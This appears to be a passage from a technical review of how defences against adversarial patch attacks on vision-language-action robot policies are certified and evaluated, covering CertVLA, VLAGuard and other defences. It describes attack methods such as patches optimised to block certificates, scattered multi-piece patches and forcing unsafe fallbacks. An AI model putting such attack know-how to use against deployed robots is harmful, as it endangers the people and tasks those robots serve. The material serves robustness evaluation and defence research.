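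The proof's one condition is two-mask correctness, which means that the classifier gives the right label for the clean image under every pair of masks. No patch of the assumed size can then change the defence's output. The first round always produces the right label at least once, so the labels can't all be the same wrong one. A wrong minority label always fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the mask that hid the patch passes the second round.

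On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, 62.1% of test images met the condition. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, about one point below the undefended classifier's. Accuracy against the best possible patch must therefore lie between 62.1% and 83.9%. These bounds hold without testing any attack, so Xiang and colleagues saw no need to run one. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image.

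### From labels to actions

CertVLA requires actions to be close rather than identical. Write A_i for the chunk of actions the policy outputs with mask i over the image, and A_ij for its output with masks i and j together. CertVLA measures their disagreement as

z_ij = d(A_i, A_ij) / Q_ij,

where d is the distance between the two chunks and Q_ij is the normal disagreement for that pair of masks on clean images, taken at the 95th percentile. Some pairs hide more of the scene than others and change the action more even without an attack. Dividing by Q_ij allows one threshold τ to serve for all of them.

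Each time the robot needs new actions, CertVLA searches for an anchor, which is a mask i for which z_ij ≤ τ under every second mask j. If it finds one, the robot executes A_i. The second masks are used only for this check, so the executed actions come from an image with a single mask, which leaves more of the scene visible. If it finds none, the robot executes an uncertified fallback action, and the whole rollout loses its certificate.

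The threshold comes from clean rollouts. For each one, CertVLA computes

max over decisions, min over i, max over j of z_ij,

which is the lowest threshold at which every decision in that rollout would have had an anchor. The standard recipe for such a calibration sorts the n scores and sets τ to the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. A new clean rollout then passes with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the others. CertVLA's designers use α = 0.5, so they guarantee certificates for only half of clean rollouts. A smaller α would certify more, but only by raising τ and tolerating larger disagreements. None of this calibration says anything about attacked rollouts.

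### An example with three masks

Suppose the camera image is a strip of six pixels and a patch is two pixels wide. Three masks, covering pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, are enough to hide the patch in any position. The action is a single number, the gripper's sideways movement in centimetres. Let Q be 0.2 for each pair of masks that includes mask 1 and 0.1 for the pair of masks 2 and 3, and let τ be 1.5. All these numbers are invented.

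The patch lies on pixels 5 and 6, where only mask 3 hides it completely.

| Anchor | Anchor alone | With mask 1 | With mask 2 | With mask 3 | Largest z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 10.5 |
| Mask 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Mask 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Only mask 3 passes, so the robot moves 1.1 cm.

An attacker could not get a large error certified by using a different patch in the same place. The values in the "With mask 3" column come from images with no visible patch pixels, so the attacker can't change them. Mask 1 passes only if its own action is within 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 cm of 0.9, and mask 2 only if its action is within 0.15 cm of 1.2. Every certified movement is therefore between 0.6 and 1.35 cm.

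The attacker does better by moving the patch to pixels 1 and 2, where only mask 1 hides it. Masks 1 and 2 together leave one pixel visible. Suppose the policy then outputs 0.2 cm, compared with 1.0 cm under mask 1 alone. Mask 1 fails with z = 4, whatever the patch looks like. Masks 2 and 3 leave the patch visible, so the attacker can try to make the policy's action under each of them differ from its action when mask 1 is added. If the attacker succeeds, no anchor passes.

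Without a patch, the same scene would have passed, because mask 3 gives the same values as in the table. A clean rollout needs just one anchor at each decision, but to guarantee a certificate under attack, the robot needs an anchor that also hides the patch.

### What the proof establishes

If a rollout keeps its certificate, the actions executed at every decision were within the tolerance of a prediction made with the patch masked out. This holds for any patch content, even if the patch moves between decisions, as long as a single mask can cover it at each decision.

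The certificate compares the robot's action with the policy's output under two masks in the situation the robot has reached, not with what the robot would have done without a patch. If the masks that cover the patch also hide the cup, the policy's output may be poor, and a certified action can be just as poor.

To extend its guarantee from actions to task completion, CertVLA adds a condition called dual-mask rollout correctness. It requires that every defended rollout whose actions stay within the tolerance of some patch-erased prediction completes the task. Under this condition, every certified rollout succeeds. The inference is valid because the theorem guarantees that certified actions stay within this tolerance, but the condition assumes most of what is difficult to show, which is that such rollouts complete the task.

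Test rollouts cannot verify a worst-case guarantee, however many are run, because the guarantee also covers rollouts in which every error is in the same direction. An error of 0.3 cm at each of 25 decisions would add up to 7.5 cm if the policy never corrected for it. CertVLA tested policies under random single and double masks, which provides evidence about typical errors but not about the worst ones.

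Refuting the condition is easier, because one certified rollout that fails is enough. An evaluator should therefore count certified failures. CertVLA's main results table gives the rates of success and certified success, but not the rate of certified failure. For example, OpenVLA-OFT failed 14% of its rollouts on Long under patch attack, and the table does not show whether any of those failures were certified.

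### CertVLA's results

The patches in CertVLA's simulated tests follow the attacks of Wang, Han and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues. A second set of tests uses an adversarial texture on an object's surface. The table gives percentages of rollouts, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Policy with CertVLA | Patch, success | Patch, certified success | Texture, success | Texture, certified success |
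|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with double masks | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These success rates are high for attacked policies, but OpenVLA's can't be compared with its results elsewhere. On Long it succeeded 88% of the time under patch attack, whereas the ordinary OpenVLA succeeds little more than 50% of the time without a patch. The extra fine-tuning must have improved the policy itself. The table has no clean column, so it does not show how much the defence lowers success when there is no attack.

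Uncertified actions were common for π0. On Spatial, it succeeded in 82% of rollouts under patch attack, but only 36% of all rollouts were certified successes, so in 46% it succeeded despite at least one fallback. Flow-matching policies such as π0 start from random noise, which may make their outputs differ more across masks.

OpenVLA-OFT's 94%, by contrast, is oddly high. Calibration with α = 0.5 normally passes about half of clean rollouts, and an attack should make passing harder. The calibration rollouts may have been few, or harder than the test rollouts.

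On a physical arm, π0.5 completed a pick-and-place task in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with a printed patch, and six of ten with the patch and the CertVLA defence. Three of those six successes were certified. The Wilson intervals for four and six successes run from 17% to 69% and from 31% to 83%, so these trials provide little evidence of whether the defence helped.

CertVLA used a certified patch width of 38 pixels and a mask width of 75 pixels as reference settings in its sensitivity tests. A 38-pixel patch covers 2.9% of a 224 × 224 image, and the 50-pixel patch common in other studies would exceed the certified width. Increasing either the certified patch size or the mask size lowered both success and certified success. Larger masks hide more of what the robot needs to see.

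Using more, smaller masks helps but requires more runs of the policy. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, 25 masks of 75 pixels cover every 38-pixel patch. Checking every anchor then takes 325 policy runs per decision, 25 on single-masked images and 300 on double-masked ones. With an 8 × 8 grid of masks, it takes 2,080. At the speed of OpenVLA in the *RECLAIM* tests, 325 runs would take nearly a minute and a half if done one after another. A search that stops at the first anchor to pass may need far fewer runs, and a graphics processor can run many images at once. PatchCleanser can usually stop after the first round on a clean image, but CertVLA needs second masks at every decision.

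### Bracketing the true success rate

Ideally, a certificate and an attack enclose the unknown value,

L ≤ S* ≤ U,

where L is the success rate proved for every permitted patch and U is the success rate under the strongest adaptive attack found. PatchCleanser supplies an L for image labels because its check runs on clean, labelled images and settles in advance what any patch could do to them.

CertVLA's certified success rate is not an L of this kind. CertVLA checks the images the robot receives during the attack, so the certificate depends on the patch. Let c(δ) be the percentage of rollouts that succeed with a certificate under patch δ. Certified successes are a subset of all successes, so S(δ) ≥ c(δ), and therefore

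S* ≥ min over permitted δ of c(δ).

The table gives c(δ) only for the patches tested, and another patch may lower it. OpenVLA-OFT's 94% is therefore an upper bound on the minimum c(δ) over all possible patches. It does not guarantee any particular success rate against a patch designed to make every anchor fail.

In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for image labels, between certificates computed before deployment and certificates for inputs that may already contain a patch. They prove that a PatchCleanser-style check can't provide the second kind. If the clean image passes and a patch of the assumed size changes the classifier's label, the patched image always fails, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. Their method uses up to four masks at once and certified 35.1% on ImageNet in this harder setting, for patches only 16 pixels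 wide. CertVLA can certify patched images with two masks because it guarantees only closeness to one patch-erased prediction, not the same action under every patch.

A true lower bound for a robot would require proof that certificates survive every permitted patch. This is feasible for a single decision. If every anchor passes on the clean image, the anchor that hides the patch will still pass on the patched image, because the patch can't affect any of its values. Proof is much harder over a rollout, because accepted actions can vary within the tolerance and lead to different later images, and the check would have to pass on all of those too. An evaluator can at least count the clean rollouts in which every anchor passes at every decision. A low count would suggest that certificates are easy to prevent, although the count is not a bound.

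The certified lower bound L and the attack's upper bound U are comparable only if they refer to the same defended policy, tasks, starting states and limits on the attacker. A certificate for 38-pixel patches and an attack with a 50-pixel patch bound different rates. If the patch may change from frame to frame, a certificate still gives a valid, though perhaps loose, lower bound for a printed sheet, but an attack gives no upper bound because the sheet can't change. Both figures also carry sampling error, about 4 percentage points either way for a rate of 60% over 500 rollouts. If L exceeds U by more than that error, either the attack broke the limits or the masks don't cover what they should.

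A wide gap between certified robustness and robustness measured under attack could mean that the proof is conservative or that the attack is weak. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares the two for certified patch detectors on image classifiers, and the gap narrowed as the patch shrank from 96 to 32 pixels.

### Attacks that prevent certification

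The most important missing test of CertVLA stays within its limits. An attacker who wants to stop it from certifying anything can maximise

min over i, max over j of z_ij,

which is the score of the best available anchor. Once this exceeds τ at one decision, the rollout has lost its certificate. The attacks in CertVLA's tests have no such term in their losses, yet π0 lost its certificate in at least 46% of Spatial rollouts.

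Losing the certificate does no harm by itself, so the outcome depends on the fallback, which is what the robot does without a certificate. If it takes the undefended policy's action, the attacker is again attacking the undefended policy. If it stops the arm, the attacker can halt the robot at will. An evaluator should force the fallback at every decision, measure the success rate and the harm, and then optimise a single patch both to prevent certificates and to corrupt the fallback action.

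Earlier masking defences had the same weakness. Minority Reports raises an alarm when masked predictions disagree. It reached 74.3% certified accuracy in Xiang and colleagues' tests, but an attacker can make it raise the alarm on every image. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who tamper with a classifier's training so they can make its certifier abstain on demand. Its conclusion that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full workload also applies to patches.

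### Attacks outside the limits

The size limit applies to the patch as it appears in the image, so a patch can exceed the limit as a wrist-mounted camera moves closer. A sheet that appears 20 pixels wide from 60 cm away reaches 38 pixels at about 32 cm and keeps growing as the gripper approaches. Resizing and compression before masking can also spread the patch's influence into neighbouring pixels. Evaluators should measure the affected region in the final image, at the point on the robot's path closest to the patch.

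Certified accuracy depends on a patch's shape as well as its area. A strip of tape 5 pixels high and 100 long covers only 1% of a 224 × 224 image, but a mask 75 pixels wide cannot cover it. When Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to every rectangle of up to 1% of the area, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares alone.

Several patches are harder to certify against than one. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of images against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one square of 2%. With 25 masks, the check for two patches has to include 12,650 combinations of four masks, instead of the 300 pairs needed for one patch.

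*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) scattered the patch over many small pieces and randomly hid parts of the image during optimisation, so that the patch would still work with some pieces masked. With 3% of the pixels, it reduced the accuracy of a PatchCleanser-defended ImageNet classifier to 10.2%. Three kinds of single-region patch with the same total area left accuracy between 80.9% and 89.5%. An older scattered attack without the random hiding left it at 56.4%, so scattering alone accounts for only part of the effect. In 49.8% of cases, PatchCleanser certified the wrong label. The attack needed no knowledge of the defence. PatchCleanser's theorem assumes that one mask can hide the whole patch, so these results do not contradict it. A simple way to test this on a robot would be to place several stickers on a workbench.

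With two cameras, one patch can appear in both images, and masking it in one leaves it visible in the other. With 25 masks per camera, a defence needs 625 joint masks, and about 195,000 pairs of them, to cover every combination of positions. Masking only one view needs less computation, but the proof then does not cover a patch in the other view. When attacking the cameras separately and together, the evaluator should also check whether the defence still issues certificates that its proof does not support.

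## What a robustness claim should report

No published proof covers whole rollouts against every permitted patch, so the evidence for a defence is usually that someone searched for a patch that defeats the defended policy and didn't find one. A robustness claim should report the attacker's access, the attack loss, the length of the search and the test conditions, so that readers can judge whether the search failed only because the attack was weak.

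### Published guidance

Most of the requirements are older than VLAs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues (2019) advised researchers working on image classifiers to define the attacker precisely, attack the defence adaptively, report accuracy without an attack, and release code and models. Their checklist also includes quick tests of whether an attack works. Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping an adaptive attack as simple as possible and choosing a consistent loss, meaning one where a better value implies a stronger attack.

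*Adversarial Machine Learning* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This taxonomy gives evaluators a shared vocabulary but not a test procedure.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of adversarial and backdoor attacks on VLAs. Such a benchmark can standardise the tasks, policies and attack code, but it can't supply a ready-made adaptive patch, because someone has to optimise that patch against the defence being tested, which may be newer than the benchmark. A good score on a fixed collection of patches therefore doesn't show that a defence withstands adaptive ones.

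The table lists the minimum a robustness claim should report. The middle column gives the source of each established requirement, and the last column contains additions inferred from how robots differ from classifiers.

| What to report | Established by | Addition for robots |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's goal, limits and access | Carlini and colleagues | Number of patches, permitted positions, cameras affected |
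| An attack on the complete, frozen defence | Athalye and colleagues; Tramèr and colleagues | Memory between frames and behaviour after an alarm |
| Losses that fit the defence | Tramèr and colleagues | At least one loss on the robot's actions |
| EOT ranges and number of draws | Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, for the method | Lasting conditions drawn once per rollout, camera noise once per frame |
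| Steps, restarts and other attack settings | Carlini and colleagues | Final patch chosen by task success and measured again in fresh rollouts |
| The worst result over all attacks | Carlini and colleagues | The worst result for each suite and patch position |
| Performance without an attack | Carlini and colleagues | False alarms per rollout and delays |
| Uncertainty | Ordinary statistics | Variation between patches as well as between rollouts |
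| Code and models | Carlini and colleagues | The patches and the outcome of every rollout |

The choice of headline figure also matters. The abstract of *RECLAIM* reports a success rate of 70% on the Object suite and at least one success on 95% of tasks. Both figures are correct for UADA patches, but the average success rate over all four suites was 52.9% under UADA and 38.3% under UPA. The 95% figure is also of little use to someone who needs the robot to work every time. Each task had six attacked rollouts, and a robot that succeeded in only 30% of independent rollouts would still complete about 88% of tasks at least once.

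A robustness claim should report clean performance separately for each policy and suite, because a defence can lower it slightly on one policy and much more on another. In the SN-TRV study, Zhang and colleagues found that their defence reduced clean success on Long by 0.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT but by 5.2 points for π0, from 81.0% to 75.8%. On Goal, it reduced the original OpenVLA's clean success by 4.8 points. The last two drops are each about two standard errors, so their exact size is uncertain.

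### Checks that the attack works

If an attack fails one of the following checks, its result shouldn't count in the defence's favour until someone has found the cause.

More optimisation steps shouldn't make the attack weaker, apart from sampling error. If the robot's success rate rises during the search, the evaluator should check the attack's loss on images not used to make the patch. If the loss got worse, the optimiser is probably unstable, for example because its steps are too large. If the loss improved, it is a poor guide to task failure and the evaluator needs a different one, because more steps with the same loss would weaken the attack further.

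A re-optimised patch should do at least as much damage as the fixed patch. If it doesn't, the evaluator should report the lower of the two task success rates and start another search from the fixed patch.

Allowing larger patches shouldn't weaken the attack, and a curve of the policy's success rate against patch size makes this easy to check. Yin and Zhang found that the undefended OpenVLA's success rate was 20–30% with a patch covering 2% of the image, 10–20% at 3%, and zero at 5%. Xu and colleagues found a similar decline for three undefended policies as the patch grew from 2% to 10% of the image. A curve for the defended policy would be more useful, because it would show the patch size at which the defence stops working.

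At the far end of that curve, a patch that fills every camera's view should do at least as much damage as a blank image. A robot that also receives joint readings might still complete some familiar tasks with blank images, so the evaluator should first measure that success rate instead of assuming it is zero.

An attacker with full access should do more damage than one with less. Xu and colleagues found this order for undefended policies. Under EDPA patches made with the target policy's own encoder, the average success rate was 35.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and 53.9% for π0. Under patches made only with the corresponding base models, the rates were 70.3% and 76.1%. If the order reverses when a defence is running, the defence is probably blocking the gradient.

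An attack can pass all these checks and still be insufficient. The checks can expose a bad search but can't identify a missing loss, such as AGSD, which the first tests of adversarial fine-tuning did not include.

### VLAGuard as a worked example

VLAGuard is a useful case because its stated threat model is strict and its physical tests are extensive. Its defence, Attention-Protective Fine-Tuning (APFT), takes SARF's three training losses and adds a fourth for changes in attention over time. Yin and Zhang had observed that once a patch captures the policy's attention, it tends to hold it in later frames. APFT therefore trains on windows of four frames and penalises

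L_tac = mean of ‖ω_t ⊙ (ΔP_t^S − ΔP_t^T)‖²,

where ΔP_t is the change in an action token's attention over the image tiles from frame t − 1 to frame t. The superscript S stands for the student policy, which sees the patch, and T for the frozen teacher, which sees the clean images. The weights ω_t emphasise the tiles most relevant to the teacher's behaviour, and ⊙ multiplies tile by tile. The student thus learns to move its attention as the teacher does, as well as to look at the same places.

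With APFT, OpenVLA succeeded on average in 76.7% of clean LIBERO rollouts, 75.9% with random noise patches, and 74.1% with patches re-optimised against the defended policy using VASA, Yin and Zhang's extension of AGSD. In physical trials of five tasks on a PiPER arm, a printed VASA patch cut the undefended policy's success rate from 71.6% to 23.0%, while the policy with APFT succeeded in 67.4% of trials with a patch. Each combination of task and condition had 100 trials, for 2,000 in total, but none tested the defended policy without a patch.

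The threat model allows the attacker gradient access to both the policy and the defence. Yet the only attack that Yin and Zhang say they re-optimised is VASA, which shares most of its loss with AGSD and targets the very attention that APFT stabilises. They also chose APFT's loss weights in pilot runs with an eye to robustness against adaptive VASA. That is a sensible way to develop a defence, but it makes VASA a poor final exam. A loss held back until the settings were final would be a better one. (SN-TRV avoids this problem for its scaling factor, which depends only on the parameter changes from other tasks.)

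The re-optimised attack also had very little effect, lowering average success by only 1.8 points more than random noise did. On Object and Goal it did slightly less damage than the EDPA patches, though the differences are within sampling error. As with SARF, it is unclear whether the defence removed the weakness or the search failed. The size curve could help to decide, but Yin and Zhang describe it only for the undefended policy. If a VASA patch covering 10% or 20% of the image still did no more damage than noise of the same size, a failed search would be the first explanation to consider.

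Several figures in the study also need checking against the original records. For adversarial fine-tuning under EDPA, it lists success rates of 0.2% on Object and 46.0% on Long, but Xu and colleagues published 41.4% and 8.8%. The earlier SARF study by Zhang and colleagues reports both unexpected values for other conditions, with 0.2% for adversarial fine-tuning under AGSD on Object and 46.0% for SARF under EDPA on Long. A copying error seems the most likely explanation.

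The tests that remove one part of APFT at a time have a similar problem. Eight of their figures exactly match the SARF study's results for the Spatial suite alone, including the spread, but the row for the complete defence matches APFT's average over all four suites. If the eight figures came from the SARF study, the table compares results from different sets of tasks and can't show how much each loss contributes.

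The ± values are ambiguous too. The SARF study labels them as standard deviations, but Yin and Zhang report many of the same numbers as standard errors over three runs. For three runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √3, so one of the labels must misstate the spread by a factor of about 1.7. Readers could quickly settle all of this from a released file with one line per rollout.

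None of these problems shows that APFT is weak. VLAGuard's results support the claim that APFT withstands VASA as Yin and Zhang ran it, but not yet the broader claim that it withstands an attacker with full access.

### Seven defences compared

The table compares the adaptive tests in each defence's own study. A dash means the study had no such attack, so there were no settings to report. The changes in clean success are four-suite averages for OpenVLA, except for SN-TRV, whose figures are for OpenVLA-OFT.

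| Defence | Attack re-optimised against it | Steps and restarts | EOT ranges | Change in clean success, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Not reported | – | – | −1.5 |
| SARF | AGSD | Not reported | Reported, but not the number of draws | −0.3 |
| VLAGuard | VASA | Not reported | Reported, but not the number of draws | −0.1 |
| SN-TRV | EDPA, on OpenVLA-OFT only | 50,000 steps; restarts not reported | Not reported | 0.0 on Goal, −0.8 on Long |
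| RECLAIM | Not reported | – | – | −1.3 |
| Consistency detector | UADA with either of two penalties, on Spatial only | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | 0.0 |
| CertVLA | None aimed at its certificates | – | – | Not in the main results table |

No defence in the table has faced re-optimised attacks from two different families of loss. The detector comes closest, but both of its adaptive attacks are versions of UADA. SARF and VLAGuard report the most complete EOT settings, and SN-TRV states its budget most clearly. Combining these practices in one study would clearly improve on every evaluation in the table.

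Xu and colleagues released their code. The SARF, VLAGuard, SN-TRV and RECLAIM papers mention no release of code or patches, although *RECLAIM* gives the random seeds for its patch positions and shuffled control.

"Not reported" means the answer is unknown, so the table doesn't rank the defences by strength. RECLAIM might survive an adaptive attack, and SARF might fail against the first action loss anyone re-optimises. The table shows how little a buyer or reviewer could conclude about either defence today.

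### The cost of a proper test

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, so testing it takes a lot of computing. In the *RECLAIM* tests, it took 0.265 seconds per control step on an RTX 4090. The step limits of the four LIBERO suites add up to 1,320. If every rollout ran to its limit, 500 rollouts per suite would take 49 hours on one RTX 4090, not counting the simulator. With RECLAIM running, they would take 101 hours, and with the faster version of PAD, more than 18 days. Successful rollouts end early, so the real times would be shorter.

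Optimising a patch through the whole policy takes more compute. If the attack processes 800,000 images, as EDPA does, and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, one patch would take about a week on the same processor. This estimate is pessimistic because an attack can process images in batches and compute all seven action tokens together. The attack also leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, so it needs much less memory than full fine-tuning. At a week per patch, five restarts for each of four losses would take about 20 processor-weeks per suite.

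These compute requirements can justify a smaller grid, but for robust fine-tuning they hardly justify omitting an adaptive attack. Adversarial fine-tuning already includes 50,000 patch updates, so anyone with enough compute to train the defence also has enough to re-optimise an EDPA patch for as many steps.

An evaluator should start with the quickest attacks, because one successful patch is enough to defeat a defence, while supporting it takes many failed attacks. An early success can make many of the later tests unnecessary. Fixed patches made with other losses come first, then short searches, then long ones with restarts. If the robot fails all of 50 rollouts under an early patch, its true success rate under that patch is probably below about 7%. On the Spatial suite, those rollouts would take at most 50 minutes of policy time, and there would be little reason to search for weeks for a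 stronger patch.

### Who should run it

Designers know their defence best and have its parameters before anyone else, so they should run the first adaptive attack. But they have less reason than an outsider to keep looking after the first few searches fail, and they may test only the attacks they designed the defence to stop. Two researchers, Zhang and Yin, co-wrote the SARF, VLAGuard and SN-TRV studies, and AGSD and VASA also come from their work. One view of how patches work therefore shaped both the attack and the defence, though this doesn't make their results wrong.

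Ideally, an outside team would receive the frozen defended policy, the code and a fixed budget, and would choose its own loss functions. It should publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Otherwise the record would contain only broken defences, and nobody could tell how hard the unbroken ones had been to attack.

Full public release is the simplest way to allow this, but it also helps attackers, because patches can transfer between related policies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack code could be misused, but justify publishing it as a way to expose weaknesses and encourage defences. For patches that work on deployed robots, it may be wiser to give the patch files only to evaluators but publish the code and results. Keeping everything private would also avoid the risk of misuse, but users would have to trust the robustness figure without being able to check it.

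### Claims limited to transferred patches

A defence can be worth using even if it does not stop every attacker. Wang, Xu and Li limit their claim to transferable patches, which an attacker makes with a public model and data from other tasks. This narrower claim is easier to support and may fit the threat that many robot owners face, but it is useful only if the evaluation includes patches that transfer well.

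The results for the undefended π0 show how much the choice of attack matters. Its average success rate over the four suites was 81.5% under patches made with EDPA on the Spatial suite, 76.3% under UPA-RFAS patches and 21.3% under VLA-Hijack patches. Testing with only the first two could have suggested that π0 hardly needed a defence. With the consistency detector and its masking, success under VLA-Hijack was 89.3%, which is good evidence for the narrow claim.

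A narrow claim still has to hold under ordinary changes in the scene. Wang, Xu and Li tested this with LIBERO-Plus, a variant of the benchmark that changes the lighting and background, and kept the detector's parameters from the original scenes. The AUROC for patch attacks ranged from 0.905 to 1.000, so attacked frames still generally scored higher than clean ones. But AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. If new lighting raised the scores of clean and attacked frames alike, the AUROC could stay high while the old threshold produced constant false alarms. The claim should include the false-alarm rate at the original threshold in the changed scenes.

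An accurate summary for this defence could read: "Under seven kinds of patch made without knowledge of the defence, OpenVLA completed at least 60% of LIBERO rollouts on average. Tests against an attacker who knows the defence cover one family of attacks on one suite." The summary also needs a date and the names of the attacks, because a new transferable attack may outperform today's, as VLA-Hijack outperformed EDPA on π0.
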